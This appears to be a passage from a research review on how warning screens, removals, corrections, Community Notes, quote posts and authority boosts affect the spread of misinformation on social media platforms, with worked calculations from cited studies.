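A warning screen could backfire by making people curious, making them resent being steered, or sending them to look for the hidden item elsewhere. In a feed, curiosity alone can't increase a photo's views. If 1,000 people scroll to an uncovered photo, all 1,000 see it. If a screen covers the photo and 850 click through, 150 fewer people see it. The photo can gain views only if the ranker treats the clicks as interest and shows the photo to more people, in this case at least 18% more (1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.18).

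Search results are different because most people never open most links. If 100 of 1,000 searchers would normally open a page, a warning that makes the page more tempting could raise that to 150.

### How many people uncover a screened image

Most people click through when a screen covers a single image. *Curiosity disturbed the cat* tested the screens that Instagram puts over graphic photos, and 80–85% of participants uncovered the image or said they would. People with more severe symptoms of conditions such as depression were no more likely to leave the image covered, although the screens are supposed to help vulnerable users. Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi (2024), in *To look or not to look*, found the same when they showed people a series of screened images.

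Over a longer session, people leave more of the images covered. In *A nervous wait* (2023), 263 American adults browsed a mock Instagram feed for five minutes. About a third of the images were disturbing and were covered by warning screens. Participants uncovered 70.7% of these on average, and about half uncovered every one. Without screens they would presumably have seen all of them, so the screens cut exposure by about 29%. A ranker would have to show the images to 41% more people to offset this reduction.

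High click-through doesn't prove that the screens made people curious. Victoria Bridgland, a psychologist at Flinders University in Australia, told The Independent that trigger warnings seem to create a "forbidden fruit" effect. Her team had asked 261 people aged 17 to 25 to record, for a week, which warnings they saw and whether they looked at the content. But a diary can't show what the same people would have looked at without a warning. Many people seek out disturbing images even when there is no warning. In *Choosing the negative*, participants who could decide what to view chose social scenes of death, violence or harm more often than neutral images.

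Resentment seems to be a rare motive. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* let people choose between original graphic images and grey or blurred versions. Of those who chose the originals, 10.2% mentioned curiosity or a preference for clarity, and 1.2% opposition to censorship. About half said they wanted to judge the images accurately, but judging them was the task, so this motive is probably less common in an ordinary feed.

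Instagram's screens reduced exposure but raised anxiety. In a second experiment in *A nervous wait*, participants could not remove the screens to see the images, and their anxiety still rose. In a third experiment, the screens did not make the images underneath any less upsetting.

Screens over false claims may work differently from screens over photos. People can't tell much about a photo from its blurred version, but someone who sees a screen over a post about vaccines may already know the claim and have no reason to click.

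### Interruptions before reading and sharing

People obey a warning much more often when they can get what they want elsewhere. In *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation*, Kaiser, Wei and colleagues (2020) adapted the warnings that Google uses for dangerous websites. They asked 40 students to look up facts in four Google searches and told them which two websites had each answer. In two of the searches, the first website carried a warning. Half of the students saw the warning next to the search result, and the other half saw a full-page warning that interrupted them after they clicked.

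| Outcome | Passive warning | Interrupting warning |
|---|---|---|
| Student went on to the flagged page | 33 of 40 searches | 18 of 40 searches |
| Student visited the other source | 11 of 40 searches | 23 of 40 searches |

Thirteen of the 20 students who saw the passive warning did not realise that it concerned disinformation, and all 13 clicked through both times.

Kaiser and colleagues then tested eight interrupting warning designs on 238 online workers, who continued past the warning 16% of the time. The workers visited a second source in 86% of searches with a warning and 19% of searches without one.

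The warning's content made little difference. Of the liberals who saw a design stating only that the website was dangerous, 85% visited another source, compared with 87% for the design that liberals understood best. Kaiser and colleagues suspect that the interruption itself changed people's behaviour, rather than anything they learned from it. If so, a platform that mistakenly put a warning over an accurate article could deter readers just as easily.

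A few students did resent the warning. One usually obeyed browser warnings but returned to the flagged site after realising that this one was about disinformation, not malware. They disliked being told what they could access. In the larger experiment, liberals and conservatives clicked through at nearly the same rate, 16% and 17%. But the questions concerned a school board recall and a county official's embezzlement, so few participants had a side to defend. Resentment could be much stronger when a warning covers a post by a politician the reader supports.

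Platforms also interrupt people who are about to share something. *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues, 2023) reviews several attempts. In one set of online experiments, people who had to explain why a headline was true or false became less willing to share false ones. A prompt that asked Twitter users to reconsider replies containing harmful language showed promise in a randomised trial. Twitter had less success when it pushed users to add a comment instead of retweeting.

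Prompting people to quote a post instead of reposting it could even help it spread. At X's August 2026 weights, a predicted quote adds five times as much to a post's score as a predicted repost. If a prompt stops 100 people from reposting and more than 20 of them quote the post instead, the score could rise, even if the quotes are hostile.

Jahn and colleagues also simulated friction that randomly stopped users from sharing. Users shared less, but the average quality of posts didn't improve, because the friction affected good and bad posts equally. Quality rose by more than a third when a small amount of friction also taught every user to choose posts by quality, though a real prompt couldn't come close to teaching everyone that. A prompt that appears only on doubtful posts could raise average quality without teaching users anything, as long as the platform picks the right posts.

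### When a warning sends people to search

Kaiser and colleagues made sure reliable alternatives were available. Outside the laboratory, someone who leaves a flagged page may search for the claim and find other pages that repeat it. Researchers call this a data void, a search in which poor sources dominate the results because little reliable material exists.

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments on whether searching online helps people judge news. American participants judged whether recent popular articles were true, and professional fact-checkers rated the same articles to provide the correct answers. In the first and fifth experiments, randomly selected participants were told to search online before answering. In the other three, participants rated an article, searched, and rated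 it again.

| Experiment | When people judged the false articles | Rise in the share rated true after searching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Within 48 hours of publication | 5.7 points |
| 2 | Within 48 hours | 7.1 points |
| 3 | Three to six months later | 6.6 points |
| 4 | Within 72 hours, COVID-19 articles only | 6.7 points |
| 5 | Within 72 hours, with searches recorded | 10.7 points |

In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly rated an article false changed their answer to true after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it true changed to false.

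The wording of the recorded searches may explain this. When people searched using a false article's headline or web address, 77% of the searches returned at least one unreliable news site in the top ten results. For other searches about false articles, the figure was 21%. One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that used this phrase, 63% returned an unreliable source, but none of those that used "famine" without "engineered" did. A warning that leaves the headline visible therefore gives readers search terms that are more likely to return unreliable sources.

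People whose search results included a lot of unreliable news became more likely to believe the false articles, while people who saw only very reliable sources did not. Aslett and colleagues caution that this comparison isn't causal, because people search differently. For example, those with weaker digital skills were more likely to paste in the headline.

Searching also raised belief in true articles, by 15 points in the fifth experiment. Perhaps finding any other page on a subject makes a story seem more credible. But in the COVID-19 experiment, belief in true articles rose by a statistically insignificant 3 points, less than half the rise for false ones. So searching doesn't reliably help people tell true articles from false ones.

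A smaller study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, found the opposite effect. In it, 104 people rated misleading videos before and after searching for information about them, and the average credibility rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. These viewers doubted the videos from the start, but many people in the experiments by Aslett and colleagues also began as doubters, so initial doubt doesn't fully explain the difference.

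None of these participants saw a warning. Aslett and colleagues told them to search, and nobody has shown how many people search because of a warning screen. If a screen led an extra 20% of users to search, and searching affected them as it did in the experiments, the share of all users who believe the claim would rise by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points. The screen would still reduce belief overall if it lowered belief by more than that in other ways, such as by discouraging people from reading the post. A direct link to a fact-check would avoid much of the problem, because users wouldn't have to choose their own search terms.

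Search engines can put their own warnings over data voids, but Google rarely did. In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) ran three rounds of searches, 1.4 million in total, that social media users had suggested to others. Google warned that the results might be unreliable for 0.021% of these searches in October 2023 and 0.015% in March 2024. By September 2024 the warning had disappeared, although the average quality of the results had barely changed. A model trained on Google's earlier warnings identified 29 to 58 times as many low-quality results pages as Google had flagged.

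In three experiments with 3,196 people, Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman (2024), in *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, found that warning banners may backfire. According to Robertson and colleagues, the banners said that a source's reputation was unknown, and they slightly reduced trust in accurate sources.

### Facebook's vaccine removals

Removal leaves nothing to click on, so people who want the material have to find a copy or a substitute. Copies of Trump's blocked tweets, for example, appeared on Facebook and Reddit.

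Facebook began removing anti-vaccine material on a large scale in late 2020. On November 18 it took down one of its largest anti-vaccine pages. It announced a ban on false claims about COVID-19 vaccines on December 3 and extended the ban to other vaccines in February 2021. In *The efficacy of Facebook’s vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023) followed 206 anti-vaccine and 110 pro-vaccine pages and groups from a year before the removals until February 2022. Only administrators can post on a page, while any member can post in a group. They projected the trends from before the removals forward and compared them with what happened.

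Posts on anti-vaccine pages fell to 49% of the projected number, and posts in anti-vaccine groups fell to 32%. But engagement in the groups was 133% of the projection. On the pages it was 73%, with a confidence interval (28% to 190%) wide enough to include nearly double the projection.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the lost engagement came back. Let p be the number of posts as a share of the projection and e the same for engagement. If removed posts would have drawn average engagement and nothing had replaced it, engagement would have fallen to p. The share replaced is therefore

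L = (e − p) / (1 − p)

If L is below 1, removal reduced engagement despite some leakage. If L is above 1, removal backfired on engagement.

| Where | Comparison | p | e | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | Projected trend | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Pages | Change on pro-vaccine pages | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Groups | Projected trend | 0.32 | 1.33 | 1.49 |
| Groups | Change in pro-vaccine groups | 0.28 | 1.22 | 1.31 |

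The removals seem to have backfired in the groups, but the evidence is weak. When the groups are compared with pro-vaccine groups, the confidence interval for e runs from 0.94 to 1.56, which puts L anywhere from 0.92 to 1.78 even if p is exact. The COVID-19 vaccines also arrived within weeks of the first removals, so interest in vaccines would have surged anyway, and the earlier trend can't account for that. The pro-vaccine groups are only a partial check, since there were just eight of them and the vaccines may have raised interest more among opponents than supporters. Engagement might have risen much further if Facebook had removed nothing.

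After Facebook's removals, anti-vaccine pages linked to each other much less, but enough links survived for followers of one page to find the others. Facebook also disrupted networks of pages and groups that posted the same link within 33 seconds of each other, but new groups then joined and reconnected them. Links to BitChute, Rumble and Gab, which had looser rules and were outside Facebook's control, became 2.9 times as common on the pages and 3.4 times as common in the groups. YouTube and Twitter were also removing COVID-19 misinformation by then, so Facebook's removals probably caused only part of this increase.

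After the removals, claims of severe reactions to the COVID-19 vaccines made up a larger share of posts on Facebook's anti-vaccine pages, perhaps because moderators had not yet caught up with new claims. The removals also seem to have reduced posts on pro-vaccine pages, which fell to 72% of the projection.

An earlier draft, *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (Broniatowski, Gu and colleagues, 2022), made a stronger claim about demand. It reported that engagement in anti-vaccine groups was 52% above the projection, and its simulation fitted the data best when removals increased people's appetite for the remaining anti-vaccine material. In the published version, engagement was 33% above the projection, and the simulation fitted best when removals moved demand to other pages and groups without reducing it. The difference matters because people who switch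 to another group haven't necessarily seen more counter-content. To find out whether removal creates new demand, Facebook could have hidden the same posts from a random half of users and counted how often each half searched for the subject or left for other sites.

### Twitter's removals and neighbouring accounts

Twitter began removing false claims about COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020, and from March 2021 it suspended accounts that broke these rules five times. *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 400 million tweets from 2020 to 2022 and sorted the accounts into 25 communities by who retweeted whom.

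After the removals began, the odds that a vaccine tweet came from the community of the most prominent American vaccine sceptics fell to 33% of the forecast. Under the five-strikes rule, the odds were 78% of the forecast, but the community's tweets got 40% more retweets per follower than forecast. Most other sceptical communities produced a growing share of vaccine tweets, and the share from all sceptical communities combined rose from about 25% before the rules to about 60% by the end of 2022.

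Sceptics' share of vaccine tweets can rise without sceptics tweeting more. If they keep posting 25 tweets while everyone else cuts back from 75 to 17, their share rises from 25% to about 60%. Many people presumably lost interest in vaccines once they were vaccinated.

The same pattern followed Twitter's removal of 70,000 accounts on January 8, 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. Vaccine tweets from the community around Trump's account dropped sharply, but two other right-wing communities later produced a much larger share of vaccine tweets than forecast, and their tweets got more retweets per follower. Earlier research had found that the mass removal reduced misinformation on Twitter overall, but it did not follow separate communities or measure long-term effects.

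Resentment may have contributed to the growth. Sceptical communities talked more about civil liberties, morality and politics under the five-strikes rule. The researchers see this as a possible sign of reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that someone has taken away, but they call the evidence tentative. Governments and employers were introducing vaccine mandates in the same period, which gave people an obvious reason to talk about civil liberties regardless of Twitter's rule.

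Broniatowski and colleagues consider it implausible that an outside event hid the policy's success, because such an event would have had to affect sceptics far more than others and last for a long time. The dispute over mandates could have done both. Canadian sceptics had one of the largest increases in activity, and opposition to mandates in Canada grew into the "freedom convoy" protests of early 2022. The researchers therefore report associations and don't conclude that Twitter's rules caused the growth. The figures are consistent with the policy having quietened the accounts it targeted while allied accounts took over much of their audience, but they can't show that people saw more anti-vaccine material than they would have without the removals.

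## What corrected users, critics and creators post afterwards

A feed can only rank what people post. If a correction halves the reach of one false post but its author responds by writing two more, the platform has gained little. Critics who attack a claim can also introduce it to people who had never heard of it.

### Users corrected by a stranger

*Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking* (Mosleh, Martel and colleagues, 2021) tested what people share after someone corrects them in public. The researchers identified 2,000 Twitter users of mixed politics who had shared one of 11 false political articles. One article claimed that Ukraine had given more money to the Clinton Foundation than any other country. The researchers then ran automated accounts that looked like ordinary people's and had at least 1,000 followers. These accounts replied to the false tweets, politely said the article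 might not be true, and linked to the fact-checking site Snopes.

MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?* reports that in the 24 hours after users were corrected, the quality of the news sources they retweeted fell by about 1%. The partisan lean of their retweets rose by just over 1%, and the toxicity of the language rose by about 3%. The tweets they wrote themselves did not change significantly.

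These are small changes over a single day. MIT News also says that corrected users "post even more misinformation", which overstates the result. The experiment measured the average quality of sources, which can fall when someone retweets a partisan site instead of a newspaper, even if both stories are true.

David Rand, one of the researchers, thinks the correction distracted people. They take some care over their own tweets but decide quickly what to retweet, so a moment of embarrassment could affect their retweets more. Political hostility is a less likely explanation, since the effects were slightly larger when the correcting account seemed to share the user's party.

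In *Individual misinformation tagging reinforces echo chambers; Collective tagging does not* (2023), Kim, Wang and colleagues studied corrections that Twitter users made on their own initiative by replying with a link to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Corrected users then cited fewer news sources from the other side of politics than users who had posted similar false claims but had not yet been corrected. Users who received Community Notes showed no significant drop.

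The replies were about twice as toxic as the notes, but the gap remained when Kim and colleagues left out the toxic ones. The automated replies in the Twitter experiment were also polite, so rudeness is probably not the main problem. Users had been citing more and more opposing sources in the weeks before a correction, so part of the later drop may be a return to their usual habits. The comparison with users who had not yet been corrected accounts for this only if the timing of corrections was unrelated to what people were about to post.

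### Users who received Community Notes

Mosleh also worked on *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, a much larger study released in August 2026. It covers 19,854 accounts and uses notes from October 2022 to June 2024. The researchers counted each account's original posts for four weeks before and after a note appeared. For comparison, they used similar posts with proposed notes that X never displayed, and counted from when a note would have appeared.

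An account's first displayed note changed its number of original posts by −0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7% to 2.6%. In the four days after the note, the number of posts that a language model rated as misleading rose by 3.8%, with an interval from −0.7% to 8.4%. This increase isn't statistically significant, but a reduction of more than 0.7% is unlikely.

The two studies measured different things:

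| | Mosleh and colleagues | Study of Community Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Reply from a stranger | Note approved by raters who usually disagree |
| Users | People who had shared false political news | Authors of noted posts on any subject |
| Posts examined | Retweets and users' own tweets | Users' own posts |
| Period | 24 hours | Four weeks (four days for misleading posts) |
| Design | Field experiment | Comparison with matched posts |
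| Result | Retweets slightly worse, own tweets unchanged | No detectable overall change |

Neither study found an average change in what people wrote themselves. The Community Notes study left out reposts, so it could not have detected the effect Mosleh and colleagues found. Notes may also make corrected users' reposts worse for a day, but a note is less personal than a reply, so they may not.

One group seems to have reacted badly, although the average doesn't show it. After the note, the quarter of accounts that had previously written the most misleading posts wrote 10.2% more posts overall. Their misleading posts rose by 8.3%, but this increase was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The misleading share of their posts stayed about the same, so they were posting more in general without switching to worse material.

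The increase was clearest, at 11.9%, for misleading posts that were neither political nor highly toxic. These users may have moved to subjects that note writers watch less closely. But few of their earlier posts were highly toxic, so an increase in all kinds of posts would also show up mostly in the milder ones.

More posts don't necessarily mean more exposure. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found that each later post received fewer reposts and replies in the first week after a note. If a group writes 10.2% more posts but views per post fall by 9.3%, its total views stay about the same (1 ÷ 1.102 ≈ 0.907).

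Tougher measures have also had mixed results. The paper cites research in which deleting rule-breaking content reduced later violations, and other research in which temporary bans led users to post more and at lower quality.

### Critics who spread the claim they attack

A rebuttal goes first to the critic's own followers, many of whom may not have heard the claim. In *Impact of correcting misinformation on social disruption*, Iizuka, Toriumi and colleagues (2022) studied an extreme case from Japan in late February 2020, when a rumour spread that the pandemic would cause a toilet paper shortage. Among the 10,000 most retweeted posts on the subject, the researchers found 11 that spread the rumour and 949 that denied it. Only 582 accounts retweeted the rumour, while 356,944 retweeted the denials.

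The researchers estimated daily views from the followers of everyone who posted or retweeted. They estimated that only about 0.4% of the denials' views came from people who also saw the rumour on Twitter that day. Some of the other viewers had presumably heard the rumour elsewhere, but many may have first learned of it from the denial.

Toilet paper then disappeared from shops, although only 6.2% of people in a government survey had believed in the shortage. Iizuka and colleagues think people bought extra because they expected others to believe the rumour, in which case the denials did harm without misleading anyone.

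The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Views of the denials peaked on the same day as sales, February 28, and a statistical model based on tweet views fitted daily sales closely. But the data cover only 19 days, and the researchers assumed that the tweets drove the buying. Empty shelves could also have prompted people to tweet that there was no real shortage. Japanese news media covered the rumour too, which could have increased both sales and views.

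If the assumption is right, the amount of correction should depend on how far a claim has already spread. In the researchers' simulations, denials increased buying when few people passed on the rumour, but a moderate number of denials reduced it when many people did. A platform that boosted an authoritative denial of an obscure rumour would therefore risk increasing buying on a large scale.

### Quote posts

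Quoting is especially good at spreading a claim to new people. *Quote RTs on Twitter* (2016) compared quotes with replies to prominent political accounts during the first months of Twitter's quote button. People who quoted a tweet had fewer followers in common with its author than people who replied to it, so quotes took the tweet further from its original audience. Quotes also averaged about 2.2 retweets, compared with 0.2 for replies.

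In *Quote Tweeting*, a PLOS Blogs review of 37 studies, Hilda Bastian gives two reasons for caution. People who quoted had more followers than people who replied, which may explain some of the difference in retweets. And a quote adds no audience if the same person would otherwise have retweeted the post.

The second objection applies more to fans than to critics. *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse* (2024) found that users who quoted Elon Musk or President Biden almost never retweeted them. Without a quote button, a critic would probably have replied, posted a screenshot or done nothing. Replying or doing nothing would have reached fewer new people.

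Posts with large audiences also seem to attract quotes from further across the political spectrum. *Quoting is not Citing* (2021) compared the politics of people who quoted a tweet with those of people who retweeted it. The political gap between the two groups was wider for tweets that had larger audiences and were further from the centre. We would expect this if boosting a post brings it to its opponents, but nobody randomly varied the audiences. A health agency's post may also be closer to the centre than a politician's, which would narrow the gap.

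Most quotes don't attack the original tweet. In the 2016 study, 4.2% disagreed with it, compared with 28.9% of replies. Disagreement is more common on disputed subjects. Bastian reports rates of 25% for quotes about COVID-19 vaccines and 33% for quotes about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. At the vaccine rate, if a boost led to 1,000 extra quotes, about 250 of them would disagree with the original tweet.

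Prompting users to add a comment before they repost would probably lower a post's score, even though it produces more quotes. When Twitter tried this, quotes rose by 26% and plain retweets fell by 23%, and the combined total fell by 20%, so quotes must have made up about 6% of the total before the prompt. At X's August 2026 weights of 5.0 for a quote and 1.0 for a repost, the points from the two actions together would have fallen by about 11%.

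Bastian found only two studies on quotes and misinformation, and none that showed how often quotes lead to pile-ons. One covered false stories about the films *Black Panther* and *Captain Marvel*. Quotes that debunked or mocked the stories seemed to spread faster among critics than the stories did. That is good news if readers take in the rebuttal, but each quote also displayed the false story.

### Whether to repeat a false claim when correcting it

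Experts used to advise people not to repeat a false claim when correcting it, because repetition makes a claim familiar and people tend to believe familiar claims. The advice drew on an unpublished experiment with a leaflet of "myths" and "facts" about the flu vaccine. Half an hour after reading it, people remembered many of the myths as facts.

*Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) tested what happens when people first meet a false claim through its correction, which is when repeating the claim should do the most damage. The three experiments had 1,718 participants and used trivia that few people had heard before. Some participants saw false claims only in a fact-check that marked them "FALSE" with a red cross, while others saw neither the claims nor the fact-check. Most participants answered questions a week later, when those who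 had seen the fact-check might remember the claim but forget the correction.

The fact-check group averaged 5.01 on questions that tested whether people reasoned as if the false claims were true, and the group that had seen nothing averaged 5.06. Weak signs of a backfire appeared in the first experiment but not in a larger repeat. Across all three experiments, the results were about nine times more likely if the fact-checks made no difference than if they had an effect.

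*Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* also found little sign of backfire in general, but the results were mixed when participants had reason to doubt the correction. Backfire appeared in their written answers but not in their ratings. This exception matters for authority boosts because they bring corrections to people who distrust the source. For example, people who distrust their local government may become more suspicious when a city spokesperson denies something.

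The belief experiments described earlier suggest that corrections usually help onlookers, who are often the only people paying attention. *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* cites a study in which Twitter users ignored 73% of the corrections they received from others. The benefits can be narrow. In *Addressing COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media Preemptively and Responsively*, corrections reduced false beliefs about the science behind the myth that hot baths prevent COVID-19, but generally did not reduce belief in the myth itself. The exception was a WHO correction posted in response to the myth, which reduced belief in it a week later.

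Critics can also use corrective comments against accurate posts. *Social corrections act as a double-edged sword* reports an experiment with 6,621 people in the UK, Germany and Italy. Corrective comments made false news seem less accurate, but they had the same effect on true news when the comments were wrong. A boosted post from a health agency could lose credibility if critics who quote it sound like fact-checkers.

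Overall, the evidence supports repeating a claim once to correct it, particularly when many readers have already heard it. Ecker and colleagues still advise against needless repetition and suggest paying attention to framing. An official who denies plans for a "carbon tax" may convince people that no tax is coming but still leave them thinking of climate policy as a tax. These experiments measured belief, so they would have missed the problem in the toilet paper case, where people could act on a rumour without believing it.

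### What creators learn from their reach

People who post regularly can see which posts do well. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking acts as a "selection environment". It rewards some messages, creators learn which ones spread, and over time the supply of messages changes for everyone, including people whose beliefs the feed never changed. This could explain how experiments can find little short-term persuasion while ranking does damage over several years.

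Suppose a platform promotes a health agency to a million people. An activist who replies to the agency appears in front of some of that audience, and one who quotes it is writing about something many people have just seen. If the attack gets twice the activist's usual views, the activist has an obvious reason to attack the agency again. Other activists can see the view counts and do the same, until attacking whatever the platform promotes becomes a reliable way to gain reach.

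The boost could also discourage critics. If it takes up space in feeds that critics used to fill, their posts get fewer views and some of them may move on to other subjects. Health agencies also learn from their engagement numbers, and might start writing more provocative posts.

Clementson's article is a commentary that argues for studying such effects; it doesn't measure how critics respond to a boost. Miyazaki and Tanaka showed that opponents of vaccines mostly reply to large accounts, and Donati and Song showed that promoted posts can attract many hostile comments. Neither study tested whether gaining attention made critics attack again.

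The study of Community Notes gives some reason to doubt that creators learn quickly. A note cuts a post's later reposts by almost half, according to Slaughter and colleagues, so creators who want reach should then avoid misleading posts. They did not do so in the days after a note. But most of a post's reposts usually come before the note, so creators may hardly notice the loss. Some may also care more about making their argument than about their reach.

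### Why feed experiments miss changes in supply

An experiment that boosts a source for only some users misses any extra posts the boost provokes, because those posts reach both the boosted users and the control group. A small test may not provoke extra posts, since creators respond to their total reach, which a small test barely changes.

In an invented example, 1,000 critics each write 20 posts a week, two of which attack a health agency. Each attack gets 2,000 views, for a total of 4 million a week. A new boost for the agency would double the views of every attack if all users had it. After a few months, the critics would notice and each write six attacks a week instead of two.

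| | Attacks per critic | Views per attack | Total views per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boost | 2 | 2,000 | 4 million |
| Boost for everyone, critics don't respond | 2 | 4,000 | 8 million |
| Boost for everyone, critics respond | 6 | 4,000 | 24 million |

Now suppose the platform tests the boost on 1% of users. They previously supplied 20 of an attack's 2,000 views and now supply 40, so the attack gets 2,020. Critics would not notice the difference or change what they write. Users in the test see twice as many attacks as other users, so the platform predicts that views will rise from 4 million to 8 million. The full launch raises them to 24 million, so the prediction misses four-fifths of the increase.

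A larger test doesn't solve the problem. If half of all users had the boost, critics might notice and write more attacks, but users without the boost would see those attacks too, so the baseline for comparison would already include the increase. The same limit applies to experiments in which outside researchers test alternative ranking algorithms on participants' feeds, including the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

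Comparisons within one platform can also mislead when the platform changes something for everyone. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) raise this problem about a well-known experiment on Facebook's feed during the 2020 US election. Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its ranking after the election to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The published experiment did not account for these changes, so readers could have mistaken the effect of the emergency feed for that of the normal one.

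To detect supply effects, a platform would have to randomize creators or whole communities instead of viewers. It could remove any extra reach that a random half of creators gain from attacking a boosted source, then count how many such attacks each half writes over the following months. This would show whether the extra reach teaches creators to write more attacks, though creators in one half might still copy those in the other. The platform could also introduce the boost in some countries before others and count new posts attacking the source in each. Most critics write mainly for people in their own country or language, so this comparison would include much of their response. But with only a few dozen countries, a single election or disease outbreak could distort the result.

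## Field experiments that put more reliable content in feeds

Several experiments have changed what people see in real feeds, and some increased reliable content with no sign that people saw more false content as a result. Most of the experiments measured effects on the people whose feeds changed, and few could have detected opponents gathering under the promoted posts.

### Facebook's test of ranking by trustworthiness

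By March 2021, Facebook's researchers had tested a feed that ranked vaccine posts by trustworthiness instead of engagement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As anti-vaccine comments began proliferating, Facebook froze*. The test included more than 6,000 users in the United States, Mexico, Brazil and the Philippines. They saw nearly 12% less content with claims that fact-checkers had debunked, and 8% more content from health authorities such as the WHO.

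Employees were delighted, and one asked, "Is there any reason we wouldn't do this?" Facebook shelved some of the study's suggestions and did not make other changes until April. It later said it had implemented many of the findings.

In the posts themselves, the test found the opposite of an exposure backfire. But the reported figures don't cover comments, which Facebook could barely monitor at the time. Comments could have changed the total. Suppose people see 0.9 comments per vaccine post and 41% of these are hostile, the values used earlier for promoted posts. Each extra health-authority post then adds 0.369 views of hostile comments. Each debunked post that disappears removes one view of the post and 0.369 views of the comments under it. The two effects cancel out if people originally saw about 5.6 health-authority posts for every debunked one:

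0.12 × 1.369 ≈ 0.08 × 0.369 × 5.6

At a higher ratio, the added hostile comments would outnumber the counter-content that the new ranking removed, but the press reports don't give the real ratio. The calculation also counts a skeptical comment as equal to a debunked post, which biases the result against the new ranking. If most users never opened the comments, the reduction would be almost unchanged.

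### Replacing the engagement score or adding to it

Facebook's test did not add an authority boost to the usual score. For vaccine posts, it replaced engagement as the basis for choosing what to show. With a boost, the score of post c becomes

S(c) + b · a(c)

where S(c) is the engagement score, a(c) is 1 for authoritative content and 0 for everything else, and b is the size of the boost. With replacement, the score is simply T(c), a rating of how trustworthy the post is.

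In this invented example, the feed has room for two of four vaccine posts:

| Post | Engagement score | Score with a boost of 0.05 | Trust rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health agency's explanation of side effects | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Health agency's celebrity video, with many angry replies | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Newspaper report | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| False claim about vaccine deaths | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

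The feed shows the celebrity video and the false claim with the boost, and the agency's two posts with the trust rating. A boost of more than 0.12 would also put all three authoritative posts above the false claim, but the celebrity video would still come first because all three get the same boost. A boost therefore favours authoritative posts over others, but which authoritative posts people see still depends on engagement, and the ones they see may be those that start the most arguments.

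The two methods also respond differently to a pile-on. Hostile replies can raise a boosted post's score, but under replacement they leave T(c) unchanged, so they still appear under the post without bringing it a larger audience. An argument under the false claim doesn't bring that post a larger audience either.

Replacing engagement with trust ratings has its own drawbacks. A wrong rating can push an accurate post far down the feed, even if many readers find it useful. The rating also doesn't reflect whether a particular user cares about the subject. And the platform still has to decide how to rank vaccine posts against birthday photos and football. If it uses engagement for that, arguments could still bring more vaccine posts into the feed.

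The Facebook result is therefore evidence for replacing the engagement score on a sensitive subject, but it doesn't show what would have happened if Facebook had kept that score and added a boost.

### Adding news on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested additions to an ordinary feed on a larger scale. It compared five alternative feeds with the platforms' own on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. The 9,386 participants were American adults who installed a browser extension. When a participant opened a feed on a desktop computer, the extension sent the platform's selected posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the participant saw them. Feeds on phones stayed the same.

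One of the five feeds, Add News, went to 1,444 people. (The group sizes in the paper add up to 9,709, apparently because they include people who did not complete the first survey.) Add News took posts from 95 outlets that two rating services, NewsGuard and Ad Fontes, rated highly. The algorithm gave left-leaning outlets a weight of 25%, moderate ones 50% and right-leaning ones 25%. It then personalised the selection by sampling 50 posts that the platform had recently shown the user and finding news posts with similar text, so a football fan might get sports news. Add News could supply up to 15% of a user's daily posts and did not remove any posts from the feed.

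The platforms' engagement scores still ordered the other posts, so Add News worked like a set of reserved slots. It began on X and Reddit on October 5 and on Facebook on October 21. Participants answered surveys just before the presidential election in November and the inauguration in January.

Add News reduced affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the opposing one, by 0.044 standard deviations. The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* estimates that American affective polarization grew by 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, so the reduction is small, equal to about 4% of that growth. The evidence for it is also borderline. Because the researchers tested five feeds, a strict correction would require a p-value below 0.01, and the p-value for Add News is almost exactly 0.01.

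News knowledge did not improve. The estimated effect was −0.089 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.22 to 0.04, so any gain was probably tiny. Each survey asked about five headlines from top stories, some of which the researchers had altered to make the headlines false. This test may have been unsuitable because people could have heard about the stories without Add News.

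With all five feeds combined, knowledge fell by 0.147 standard deviations among participants who were not Democrats, while Democrats showed no significant change. The fall would be a serious side effect if promoting news caused it, but the figure mixes very different feeds and is one of 24 subgroup results in the same table, so the finding should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Add News also made people's experience of social media slightly worse, by 0.068 standard deviations. The survey asked whether users had learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, seen something bad for the world or had an experience that affected them negatively. Stray and colleagues don't know why the score dropped, but they suggest that bad news upsets people, or that users missed posts from accounts they had chosen to follow. Hostile comments under the news posts could also have contributed,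 but the survey did not ask about them.

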